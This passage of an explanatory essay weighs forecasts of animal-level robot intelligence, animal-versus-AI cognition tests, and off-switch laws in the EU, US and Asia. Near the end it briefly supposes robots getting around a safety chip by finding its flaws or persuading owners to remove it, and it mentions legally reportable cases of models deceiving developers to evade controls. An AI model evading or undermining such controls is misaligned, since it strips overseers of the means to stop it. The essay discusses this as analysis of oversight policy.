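He attributes this to today's systems lacking a world model, which he defined in an April 2026 lecture as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A machine with a good world model could compare the results of several actions before choosing one. He illustrates the difficulty of prediction by standing a pen on its tip. Any toddler knows that the pen will fall when he lets go, but nobody would bother to guess the direction. A system that has to produce one detailed prediction will pick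 a direction and almost certainly be wrong. AMI Labs is developing a design called JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), which predicts an abstract summary of the scene and leaves out unpredictable details. He says the company's video models can already spot physically impossible events.

LeCun gives no year for rat-level or cat-level intelligence. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said in the April lecture that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path towards human intelligence. He expected reaching it to be harder than people think, as it had always been over the previous seventy years.

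Investors have put more than a billion dollars into AMI Labs based on this diagnosis, so LeCun, too, has a stake in it. The lack of domestic robots shows that no method, including his own, has worked well enough yet. It doesn't establish his claim to the BBC that LLMs are "largely hopeless for robotics". Many robot developers are now training models that combine language, vision and action, and these models might have fallen short so far because of too little data, poor robot hands or the design LeCun objects to.

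### The case for speed, and a survey

The boldest forecasts come from companies that sell humanoid robots. Brooks cites a chief executive who expects them to be in 10 per cent of American households by 2030. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so that would be about 13 million humanoids within four years. iRobot took more than twenty years to sell its 55 million robots, which are far simpler and cheaper. Brooks also notes that the companies' plans for home robots all involve a person operating the machine remotely.

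But in December 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* quoted several industry executives who wanted to lower expectations. One of them, Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. He thought the idea was right but the technology was not ready yet.

A better argument for expecting fast progress is that experts have also underestimated it. Ingmar Posner, a professor of applied AI at Oxford who agrees with LeCun about world models, told the BBC that anyone asked in 2017 or 2018 when something like ChatGPT would exist would have said it needed decades of work. It appeared in November 2022, much sooner than the usual pace of AI research in 2018 would have suggested. Robotics may not see a similar surprise, since parts wear out and mistakes break things.

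Surveying many experts at least averages out individual enthusiasms. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues, 2018) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, of whom 352 replied. The questionnaire included a few physical tasks, each put to only some of the respondents. The median respondent gave an even chance that within 5.6 years, or by about the beginning of 2022, it would be feasible for a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing shop. The equivalent figures were 8.4 years for assembling any LEGO set from its instructions with non-specialised robot hardware, and 11.8 years, or 2028, for a two-legged robot that could beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets.

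The first two dates have passed, but it is hard to judge whether the forecasts were right. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories that chose to do it could succeed within a year, so the absence of laundry robots from the shops doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. The requirement that the robot work "as fast" is a better test. Robots do fold clothes in demonstrations, but in January 2026 Brooks still described the grasping in humanoid companies' videos as painfully slow. On that evidence, the laundry forecast was probably too early. The respondents also worked on machine learning in general, and probably few of them had spent much time getting robots to handle objects.

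### Scoring Moravec stage by stage

Moravec's forecasts are old enough to check against what has happened, and unlike Kaku, he said what the robots at each stage would do. The dates below come from the undated slides and the 2008 article, and from his 1999 book for the mouse stage.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large industrial markets for robots that see in three dimensions | 2005 | Missed |
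| Vacuum cleaner that maps the home and empties itself | 2010 | On sale in 2018 |
| Household robot with arms that runs several programs | 2015 | No general product that works unaided |
| Lizard-level robot that does most simple chores | 2010 or 2020 | Missed |
| Mouse-level robot that learns from experience on the job | 2020 or 2030 | Depends on the definition |

Moravec's best forecast was about robot vacuum cleaners. In the abstract that accompanies the slides, he expected small ones in homes around 2005, and iRobot had launched the Roomba in 2002. The slides describe a much better machine for 2010 that would map the house, plan its own routes, recharge itself, empty its dust into a larger container and work for months unattended. As Moravec pointed out, the Roomba still moved at random and got trapped in clutter in 2008. iRobot's i7+, which could map a home and empty its own bin, went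 on sale in 2018, so Moravec described the product accurately but expected it about eight years too early.

The industrial forecast failed faster. Moravec expected owners to fit a standard "navigation head" full of cameras to existing transport and cleaning machines. By 2008, according to his article in Scientific American, only about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were working worldwide, and the companies that had made them were struggling or gone. Seegrid, the firm he had helped to found, had sold its first dozen robots by the end of 2007. He explained that customers would send back a robot that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, but would forgive a breakdown after six good months. Research robots at the time could run for only days. Brooks would call this the gap between a demonstration and deployment, which graphs of computing power don't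 show.

Moravec listed vacuuming, dusting, delivering packages and taking out the garbage as chores for the lizard-level robot, which was to be as big as a person and run at 20,000 MIPS. Robots have had that much computing power for years, but Brooks's scorecard suggests that they still can't reliably do these chores in an ordinary house. This counts against Moravec's method, at least as a way of predicting when useful robots will arrive.

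A robot that fails to deliver a parcel or take out the garbage falls short of the job Moravec described, but that doesn't show it is less intelligent than a lizard. These chores may need more than a lizard's intelligence, in which case Moravec could have been right about the computing power and wrong about what robots would be able to do with it.

### Why nobody can score the mouse

The same problem is worse at the next stage, Moravec's mouse-level robot, which was to have 100,000 MIPS and learn from reward and punishment. Moravec promised that it would keep improving at its job in the customer's house, but most robot training now takes place before the robot reaches its owner. A supporter could still say that the forecast was more or less on time in two respects, because the hardware is available and developers now train robots by reinforcement learning, which works on much the same principle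 as reward and punishment.

Brooks would say that robots have not reached the level of a mouse, because today's systems have no continuing existence from one day to the next. LeCun would say that they have not reached the level of a rat, because they don't understand the physical world well enough. Real rodents have both traits, but a robot could acquire one without the other. A mouse also finds food, hides from cats and raises its young, but a buyer would want none of this from a robot and would prefer something mice don't do, such as emptying the dishwasher.

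A forecast that robots will be "as smart as a mouse" can be tested only if someone chooses the tasks in advance, specifies how well the robot must do them and with how much training, and lets someone other than the forecaster judge the result. Researchers have built tests that give machines tasks designed for animals, but none of these forecasters tied his date to such a test. Kaku gave no dates for robots as smart as a mouse or a dog, so the timing of those forecasts cannot be checked.

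Predictions of human-level AI have the same weakness. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions that gave a date for it, going back to 1950. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and recent predictions were much like old ones that had already failed. In both 2000 and 2008, Moravec put human-level hardware 20 or 30 years away, which is close to the pattern. Kaku's forecast of ninety years for monkey-level intelligence is well outside it, though a distant date takes longer to disprove and is not necessarily more accurate.

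Armstrong and Sotala thought the experts' poor record was to be expected. Expert judgement tends to be good where people get quick feedback on their mistakes and can break a problem into parts, as weather forecasters can. Someone who predicts human-level AI may wait a whole career to find out whether they were right. Brooks's predictions about household robots are closer to weather forecasts, since he has to review each one every January and say whether it has come true. But he also predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048, and he will get almost no feedback on that until he is in his nineties.

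## Tests that compare machines with animals

Moravec, Brooks and LeCun all compared machines with animals without giving both the same task. A few researchers have tried to test both on the same task, or on similar ones. Their results are more useful than another forecast, but it is surprisingly hard to design a task that is equally fair to a program and a rat.

### Animal psychology as a video game

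Psychologists have spent more than a century devising tests for subjects that can't follow instructions. In a typical test, an animal watches food disappear behind a screen, and the experimenter notes whether it looks there. Researchers at Cambridge, Imperial College London and elsewhere turned hundreds of these tests into a video game, the Animal-AI Environment, which they released in 2019. The player steers a small ball around a fenced arena and must collect green and yellow balls, which stand for food, before time runs out.

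In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) describe 300 tests with three variants each, arranged in ten levels. In level 1 the food lies in the open. In level 8 it goes out of sight, and the player has to remember that it still exists. In level 10 the player must push or pull other objects to reach the food, for instance using a U-shaped block to drag it out of a deadly red zone. The group also held a competition in 2019. Developers could train their programs in the arena with all its objects but did not see the tests. More than 60 programs entered, most of them neural networks that had learned by trial and error.

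*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the programs on 40 of the tasks. No animals took part. The children earned an average of 61 per cent of the available points, and the programs earned 34 per cent. The programs kept up with the children on the first two levels, where the player mostly has to reach food or choose between foods, but fell behind when walls got in the way or food went out of sight. At least six children solved every task, including the ones with tools, which most children and programs failed.

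The children had twice as much time as the programs, to allow for slower reactions, so the gap in points is not exact. A more telling result is that the programs' scores changed significantly when the walls, floor and ceiling were an odd colour, even though the player still only had to reach the food. The colour of the surroundings should not affect a program that had learned to look for food, so some of them had probably learned a shortcut that happened to work in the training arena.

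Later programs did not do much better. Voudouris and colleagues trained Dreamer-v3, an algorithm that had set records in Minecraft, for 25 million steps on versions of the test tasks. Dreamer-v3 would have come 25th in the 2019 competition, and a program with a few handwritten rules, such as "turn towards food", would have come 27th. Another standard learning algorithm, PPO, would have come 61st out of 64, one place behind a program that moved at random. Dreamer-v3 builds a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions, which is roughly what LeCun says machines need. Its middling result shows that having some world model is not enough, though longer training or a better order of training tasks might have helped.

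Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, then gave the game to three large language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a picture of the arena and replied with commands to go forward a given distance or turn by a given angle. The models solved some of the tasks in levels 1 and 2 and almost none in the later levels. They never beat the ten best programs from 2019, and the children did better than the models throughout. Showing the models a worked example made no clear difference.

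Clumsy controls may explain part of this. A model that turned all the way around got no picture until it finished, so it could miss food to one side. It often aimed slightly off, rolled just past the food and had to start again, and the experimenters could afford only 30 sets of commands per task. Children would also have done worse if they had been limited to 30 sets of written instructions and could look up only between them.

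Animal psychologists know that an animal can fail a test despite having the ability being tested. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, give the example of dogs, which early researchers thought could not keep track of hidden objects. An experimenter would put a treat in a container, carry it to a hiding place out of the dog's sight, leave the treat there and show the dog the empty container. The dogs did not go to the hiding place. The container turned out to be distracting them, and other tests suggest that dogs do keep track of hidden things.

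In the most recent tests, the set-up can greatly affect a model's score. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, found that leading models still scored near chance on several classic tests of animal cognition. Bugaud (2026) gave language models CheeseBench, a set of rodent experiments with each maze drawn in text characters. Models whose weights anyone can download stayed well below the approximate scores of real rodents, but the best commercial models largely closed the gap. One model's score ranged from 20 to 57 per cent depending only on how the experimenter presented the maze and received the answers.

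If so, AI systems reached the level of a rat in 2026, at least on written versions of rat experiments. A model given a text map doesn't have to see or smell its way around the maze or move a body, as a real rat does. The models' training data probably also included descriptions of these experiments, which are common in psychology textbooks. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) sensibly varied the controls in *Claude plays robotics*, where language models ran simulated robots and a real four-legged one, sometimes by commanding the motors directly and sometimes through more abstract instructions.

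### Bees and image classifiers

A 2004 experiment with honeybees allows a comparison at the bottom of Kaku's scale. Biologists trained the bees to fly into a maze, look at a picture, and then choose among four pictures further on. Landing on the matching picture earned a bee sugar water. After about 80 rewarded visits over three days, each bee chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing.

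The biologists then used four new pictures, and the correct choice was the one that showed the same kind of thing as the sample, such as a star-shaped flower or a landscape. The bees had never practised this, but they still chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time. They did no worse than with identical pictures, so their main difficulty may have been seeing the pictures. From where a bee made its choice, it saw each picture at a resolution of perhaps 20 by 20 points.

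In 2021 an intern at Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Carlsmith had estimated the brain's computing power, looked for a program to compare with the bees. The intern chose a neural network that sorted small photographs into five categories after seeing one example of each. It was right 72.8 per cent of the time, which was the weakest performance on the list of published results and the closest to the bees'. The bees had chosen among four options, which is easier than choosing among five, and a rough conversion put them at 55 per cent on the network's task.

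The network also needed far less computing, about 20 million operations per picture compared with an estimated 20 billion for a bee. On these figures, it was a thousand times more efficient. The estimate for the bee was based on the number of connections in its brain, the share of the brain that deals with sight and learning, and a guess that the bee took five seconds to decide.

That factor is less impressive than it sounds, because engineers had built the network for this one job, while a bee also uses its brain to fly, find its way home and tell other bees where the flowers are. The intern acknowledged that the comparison was unfair to the bees in several ways. The bees had also worked out for themselves that a rule about identical pictures extended to similar ones, without first being shown thousands of labelled photographs. The experiment supports the narrow claim that by about 2020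 a program could match an insect at one of the hardest visual tasks an insect can learn. It doesn't show whether a robot is "as smart as a bug", because sorting photographs is a tiny part of what a bug does.

### Why animals outrun robots

Robots do worse at physical tasks. In April 2024 Samuel Burden of the University of Washington, Maxwell Donelan of Simon Fraser University and their co-authors published a review of research on running in *Science Robotics*. According to CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals* (2024), they drew on data from dozens of studies and found that animals, from cockroaches to cheetahs, outran comparable robots in almost every case. In their abstract, reproduced in Robophilosophy's *Why Animals Can (Still) Outrun Robots*, they write that animals are more agile, go further and cope better with difficult conditions.

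The University of Washington's *Why can animals outrun robots?* (2024) tests whether the reason is that muscles are better than motors. It divides a runner into five systems and compares the best natural and artificial versions of each: the power supply, the frame, the actuators that move it, the senses, and the control. With few exceptions, the engineered parts were as good as the animal's or better. Burden concludes in the paper that the animals' advantage must lie in how their parts are combined. His co-author Kaushik Jayaram called the situation "kind of upsetting" for an engineer.

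The study attributes the gap to integration by elimination, since none of the parts explains it. But a robot can't combine the best version of every part. The strongest motor may be too heavy for the lightest frame, and the best battery may not deliver power quickly enough for the motor. In a muscle, by contrast, the same tissue pulls, absorbs shocks and senses how far it has stretched. The study also weakens forecasts based on computing power, because control was among the systems in which engineers had already caught up.

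Robots have since become much faster on roads. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and only six finished. The winner took two hours and forty minutes and needed its batteries changed during the race. At the 2026 race, a robot built by the phone company Honor won in about 50 minutes, several minutes faster than any human has run the distance. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had given even odds that a robot would beat the best human runners over five kilometres by 2028. The Honor robot kept up the pace needed to do that for more than 20 kilometres.

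A road race is a good test of speed but not of the other things Burden and his co-authors cared about. The course was smooth and closed to traffic, and each team could prepare its robot for that course alone, whereas a cockroach runs over whatever is in front of it.

### An embodied Turing test

Tests like these each measure one skill. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022), written by 27 neuroscientists and AI researchers including LeCun, proposes a test for the whole animal. The proposal builds on Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine passes if a judge who converses with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. In the "embodied Turing test", an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the real one. Each species has its own test, so an artificial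 beaver has to build dams and an artificial squirrel has to jump between trees.

Biologists now have large recordings of how many species behave throughout the day, and these would be the standard for judging machines. The group suggested working up through worms, flies, fish, rodents and primates, so that each stage could build on the one before. They expected the last step, from animals to people, to be the smallest. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the skills that let animals move about and handle things, while abstract thought is recent and rests on those older skills. In 2022 they judged that no AI system was close to passing.

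Testing whether an observer can tell a machine from an animal would give Kaku's forecast a definite way to judge whether a machine has reached the level of a mouse, which it now lacks. But the test would be an odd measure of intelligence, because a robot that built better dams than any beaver would fail if the observer could tell the difference. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, which also requires the activity inside the model to match the activity in a brain. That makes sense for scientists who want to understand brains, but someone who wants to know whether a robot is dangerous has no reason to care whether its internal activity matches an animal's.

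The proposed order also looks less certain than it did in 2022, because language models have advanced far in abstract thought without first acquiring the skills of a fish. In a short statement in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Zador still sees a gap in the most basic abilities. He writes that even the simplest animals live on their own for years and find their way and their food without constant supervision.

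### Simulated flies and rats

The nearest thing to a candidate for the test is a virtual rat that Diego Aldarondo, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. They recorded the movements of real rats, built a physically realistic simulated body with a skeleton and joints, and trained a neural network to make the body copy the recorded movements. The virtual rat walks, rears and grooms much as a real rat does. The network's activity also predicted activity in the movement areas of the real rats' brains better than a description of the movements alone did.

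The network always has a recorded movement to copy, so it controls a body without having to decide what to do. In terms of Kaku's scale, it resembles a rat only in how it moves, because it doesn't get hungry, learn where food is or run from cats.

Researchers have simulated both the brain and the body of the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a working simulation of more than 125,000 neurons from a map of one fly's brain that other scientists had spent years tracing. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the signal spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on living flies confirmed many of the simulation's predictions about which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. In 2025, Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues reported that they had built a detailed simulated fly body and networks that could make it walk and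 fly realistically, in some tests by using its simulated eyes.

The simulated neurons were very simple, and their connections did not change with experience, so this brain could not learn. It also had no hormones and no body. The fly simulations have reproduced a set of movements and reflexes, but none has produced a fly that could look after itself for a day, which is the sort of ability the embodied Turing test requires. If a simulation with a nearly complete wiring diagram still falls short of an insect, "insect level" is a more demanding standard than Kaku suggests.

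### What robots can do in 2026, and Moravec's paradox

Robots are reliable when someone has arranged their surroundings to suit them or when a job requires only one kind of action. They clean floors, move shelves around warehouses and lift parcels out of bins with suction cups. Four-legged robots can inspect industrial sites and climb their stairs. Robots are less reliable when a job has many steps and involves many kinds of objects.

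A contest gives a better idea of what robots can do than companies' videos, which leave out the failed attempts. In 2025 researchers at Stanford ran the BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which each team's program controlled the same two-armed robot through 50 household chores. The winning team scored 26 per cent, including partial credit for chores the robot left half done. The chores took place in a simulated house, where greasy objects don't slip and wrist motors don't wear out, and the teams had thousands of recorded demonstrations to learn from.

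AI without a body is in a very different position from robots. In September 2026 an AI model solved nearly all the problems in a test of research-level mathematics. Few mathematicians could solve more than a handful of these problems, though nearly all mathematicians can do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

Moravec had noticed the same pattern in the 1980s. He wrote in *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to get a computer to play draughts or do an intelligence test like an adult, and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec's paradox is that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and vice versa. He argued that this is because our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, so we do both well without noticing. Arithmetic and logic are so new to us that we do them slowly and badly,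 and a machine does not have to be very good at them to do better than we do.

Another explanation, which doesn't involve evolution, is that robots are behind because they have less to learn from. People have written down an enormous amount of mathematics and computer code, and a program can check many of its own answers in those subjects, but there is no similar record of physical skills such as how hard to grip a wet glass. If this explanation is right, robots might catch up quickly once someone collects the data. Brooks also thinks robot hands are not good enough, as he explains in his essay on dexterity.

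Moravec's paradox is also only a rule of thumb. Recognising objects in photographs was once a standard example of a task that was easy for people and hopeless for computers, but computers now do it well. The half-marathon in Beijing suggests that running on a road may also be becoming easier for robots. Moravec expected the paradox to disappear once robots had enough computing power. So far it has weakened for some tasks and grown stronger for others, which makes it harder to give a machine a single rank among the animals.

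### Whether there is one animal scale

Even if someone could measure all of a machine's abilities exactly, they would still have to place it on the scale of insect, mouse, dog, monkey and human. Many biologists deny that such a scale exists.

In 1969, the psychologists William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell made the classic case against ranking animals on a single scale. They complained that their colleagues still used a ladder dating back to Aristotle, with fish near the bottom, then reptiles, rats, cats and monkeys, and humans at the top. Experimenters who found that monkeys learned something faster than cats, and cats faster than rats, would write as if the results showed how intelligence had evolved. But monkeys did not evolve from cats, or cats from rats. Their ancestors diverged tens of millions of years ago, and each group has been adapting to its own way of life since.

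Genetic evidence makes the order of animals on Kaku's scale look even odder. Mice are more closely related to monkeys and humans than dogs are, because the ancestors of dogs branched off first. A scale based on kinship with humans would place the dog before the mouse.

Defenders of the scale could reply that it measures ability, so ancestry doesn't matter. Some evidence supports this. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published results from two self-control tests on 36 species of mammals and birds. In one, the animal sees food inside a transparent tube and has to go round to the open end instead of reaching straight for it and hitting the plastic. Species with larger brains tended to do better. Among primates, species that do well on one kind of problem also tend to do well on others, much as people's scores on different parts of an intelligence test tend to rise together.

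Birds do not fit the pattern. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the tube test to ravens, which did as well as chimpanzees even though ravens' brains are a small fraction of the size. Scrub jays, also in the crow family, seem to plan meals. In a 2007 experiment, jays spent some mornings in a room where they got breakfast and others in a room where they did not. When they unexpectedly had a chance to store food in the evening, they put more of it in the room without breakfast. Dogs have a better sense of smell than any monkey, and many dogs follow a pointing finger better than chimpanzees do.

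Scientists sometimes disagree about the abilities of even well-studied animals. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can work out what other people know, and treats it as settled that chimpanzees lack this ability. But in 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues tracked the eyes of apes watching a film and found that they looked towards the place where an actor wrongly believed an object to be, as if they expected him to search there. Researchers still dispute how to interpret this result. If an ape's score depends on whether the experimenter measures its gaze or its choices, a machine's rank relative to the ape is at least as uncertain as that score.

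The animal scale therefore has some meaning for closely related species and a limited range of problems. It becomes much looser when it includes insects, birds and dogs. All animals have to eat, stay alive and reproduce, so they still share a basic set of skills. Machines don't necessarily share even those skills, because a machine can be excellent at one task and unable to do anything else.

### Monkeys and mirrors

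Kaku sets the threshold for danger at the intelligence of a monkey, because he expects robots at about that level to make their own plans and perhaps become self-aware. Experiments on animals don't support that threshold.

The usual test of self-awareness in animals is the mirror test, which Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970. He let chimpanzees get used to a mirror for ten days, then anaesthetised them and put a spot of red dye above one eye and on one ear, where they could neither see nor feel it. When the chimpanzees woke up and saw the mirror again, they touched the marks on their own faces. The monkeys he tested did not, and went on treating the reflection as another monkey. Orangutans have since passed the test too, but most monkeys have failed, even after years of living with mirrors.

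Training can change how monkeys respond to mirrors. In 2015 Liangtang Chang and colleagues reported an experiment in which rhesus monkeys sat in front of a mirror while a laser shone on their faces. The light was irritating at first, so the monkeys learned to connect the spot in the mirror with the place where they felt it. After weeks of practice, most would touch a mark they could see only in the mirror, and some began to use the mirror to inspect parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see. The experiment can't easily show whether the training gave the monkeys a new ability or taught them to use a mirror for one they already had.

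In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues gave the mirror test to cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off other fish. After seeing a brown mark on their throats in the mirror, the fish scraped their throats on the bottom. Gallup and others doubt that this shows self-awareness, because cleaner wrasse would naturally be interested in a brown spot that looks like a parasite. Dogs fail the test, but they rely on smell and may not care what they look like. Monkeys have some knowledge of themselves that the mirror test doesn't detect. In a 2001 experiment by Robert Hampton, rhesus monkeys could turn down a memory test for a smaller reward, and they tended to do so when they had forgotten the answer.

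If passing the mirror test marks the beginning of self-awareness, the threshold is either at the chimpanzee, one step above the monkey where Kaku places it, or at a fish, far below the mouse on his scale. If the test isn't a good measure, nobody has a better one that singles out monkeys. Planning doesn't single them out either, since scrub jays store food in places where they have learned they will get no breakfast.

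The mirror test would be even less useful for robots. A programmer could have a robot compare its reflection with a stored picture of itself and reach for any difference. The robot would pass a test that most monkeys fail, but it would be no more likely than a household appliance to form its own goals.

### Danger without a monkey

Machines have been acquiring the abilities of monkeys separately and in a different order. In 2026 an AI agent can follow a plan for hours, which no monkey can do, but a household robot cannot reliably tidy a room. A monkey can climb, handle objects, recognise its rivals and wait for a good moment to steal their food, and it needs all of these abilities to survive. "As smart as a monkey" therefore sounds like one level of threat, but a machine with some of these abilities may lack the others.

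A forecast that robots will become dangerous when they reach a monkey's intelligence can then be wrong in two ways. Kaku's faulty drone needs only to recognise a human shape and fire, so it could kill people with little more than the abilities of an insect. Machines might also learn to deceive people or break into computers before they match a monkey's full range of abilities. Such a machine could still rank low on the scale because it failed every test of climbing and grasping.

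It makes more sense to ask which abilities would make a robot dangerous than which animal it resembles. To carry out a murder, a robot has to be able to harm someone physically, go on acting without supervision and keep to a plan when something gets in its way. Researchers can test each of these abilities separately.

The uneven pattern also undermines the order of Kaku's timetable, in which robots become dangerous long before they can evade the chip. Finding a flaw in a safety device, or persuading its owner to remove it, takes reasoning and language, the skills machines have learned fastest. Some developers already build language models into the software that controls their robots. Such a robot might be able to get around its chip long before it could do simple manual tasks such as peeling a banana.

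## Proposals and laws that call for an off switch

In February 2017, a year before newspapers reported on Kaku's chip, the European Parliament asked robot designers to build in kill switches. Since then, lawmakers and officials in Europe, America and Asia have included off switches in laws, bills and draft standards. The main texts differ in who can use the switch and what it stops.

| Text | Status | Who can use the switch | What it stops |
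|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament resolution (2017) | Voluntary advice | Not specified | A robot |
| Korean informatisation law (2020) | In force | A developer or provider, when a government agency asks | An AI system or service |
| EU Machinery Regulation (2023) | Applies from January 2027 | A human supervisor, from a distance | A self-driving machine |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (2024) | Applies from December 2027 | The people who oversee the system | A high-risk AI system |
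| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed | The developer | A large AI model and the copies the developer controls |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Bill in Congress | The developer, if necessary on government orders | An AI model, or access to it |
| Chinese ethics standard for humanoids (2026) | Draft | The user | The robot's emotional mode |

### The European Parliament's request

The 2017 resolution dealt mainly with who should pay when a robot causes damage. In an annex, under the heading "Licence for Designers", the European Parliament (2017) advised designers to include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are "consistent with reasonable design objectives". According to the European Parliament's summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, 451 members voted for the resolution and 138 against, with 20 abstentions.

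Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* explains that members of the European Parliament wanted people to be able to turn robots off in emergencies. Their proposal was not binding, because the code of conduct was voluntary and the Parliament could only ask the European Commission to propose a law.

The resolution also cites Asimov's Three Laws, which Kaku had named as a precedent for his chip. But the members treated the Laws as rules for the people who design, make and operate robots, on the grounds that the Laws cannot be converted into machine code.

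Elsewhere in the resolution, members warned that someone might hack or switch off a robotic device inside a person's body, which could endanger the person's life. Anyone who merged with a machine, as Kaku recommends for the far future, would have good reason to object to a kill switch in it.

### The stop button in European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, goes further than the Parliament's advice. For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to let human overseers interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk.

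In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, compares these provisions with those in 39 other laws, standards and company policies. Perez points out that the Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how to reach one. It also gives no public authority the power to press the button. Officials can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but the company may have up to 15 working days to comply.

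The duties on providers and deployers have not started. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the date for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes these as stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and gives a date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The first systems required to have a stop button under Article 14 will therefore mostly be software for tasks such as sorting job applications.

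Robots come under different rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the Omnibus moved machinery to another part of the AI Act, so most of the high-risk duties no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write the corresponding requirements into machinery law so that they apply from 2 August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*.

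Until then, robot makers in Europe will mainly have to follow the Machinery Regulation, which becomes mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). EU law has long required emergency stops on most machines. The Regulation adds rules for machines that drive themselves, such as driverless tractors. Such a machine must send information and alerts to a human supervisor, who can stop and restart it, according to *The new Machinery Regulation is published* by CEMA, the farm machinery trade association. HMS Networks, which makes industrial communication equipment, says the supervisor must be able to do this remotely.

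Under this arrangement, the machine reports a possible problem and a person decides whether to stop the machine, whereas Kaku would leave both tasks to his chip. A remote supervisor depends on the machine's reports, however, and may never learn of a danger it fails to detect.

### Shutdown orders in America and Asia

California's SB 1047 covered large AI models rather than robots. It would have required developers to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown", which, Perez explains, meant stopping a model's training, the model itself and every modified version under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would use this power, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people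 used them.

The limit to versions "under the developer's control" would have mattered for robots. If a robot maker downloads a model and runs it on the robots' own computers, the developer cannot switch it off. If the robots instead depend on the developer's data centre, a full shutdown could stop all of them at once, including any that are carrying someone.

In 2025 California passed a weaker law, SB 53. It requires developers to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, but it gives nobody the power to stop the model.

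The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off a particular user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. After an incident of a kind defined in the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. A developer could ask for a review within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. Congress had not passed the bill when Perez published his paper in October.

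The American government had already stopped two AI models without such a law. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. The order worked quickly because Anthropic controlled access to the models. To stop thousands of privately owned robots with their own computers, a government would need a way to reach each one.

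South Korea has had a shutdown provision since 2020. The head of any central government agency can ask a developer or provider to activate an "emergency shutdown" if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because the power is spread across the central government and no office has the job of using it. He thinks Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, assigns responsibility more completely. After a serious incident, companies there must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also require a suspension or recall.

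### China's switch for emotions

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed an ethics standard for humanoid robots that work closely with people, for example in childcare or elder care. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, reports that each robot would need a one-touch control that turns off its emotional mode but leaves the robot on.

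The ministry is worried about people who become too attached to their robots. Under the draft, robots could not encourage emotional dependence, would have to keep identifying themselves as robots, and would need the user's agreement before any intimate contact. Each robot would carry a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators could trace who was responsible for an incident. The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot helped write the draft, and the public could comment on it from 3 to 9 December.

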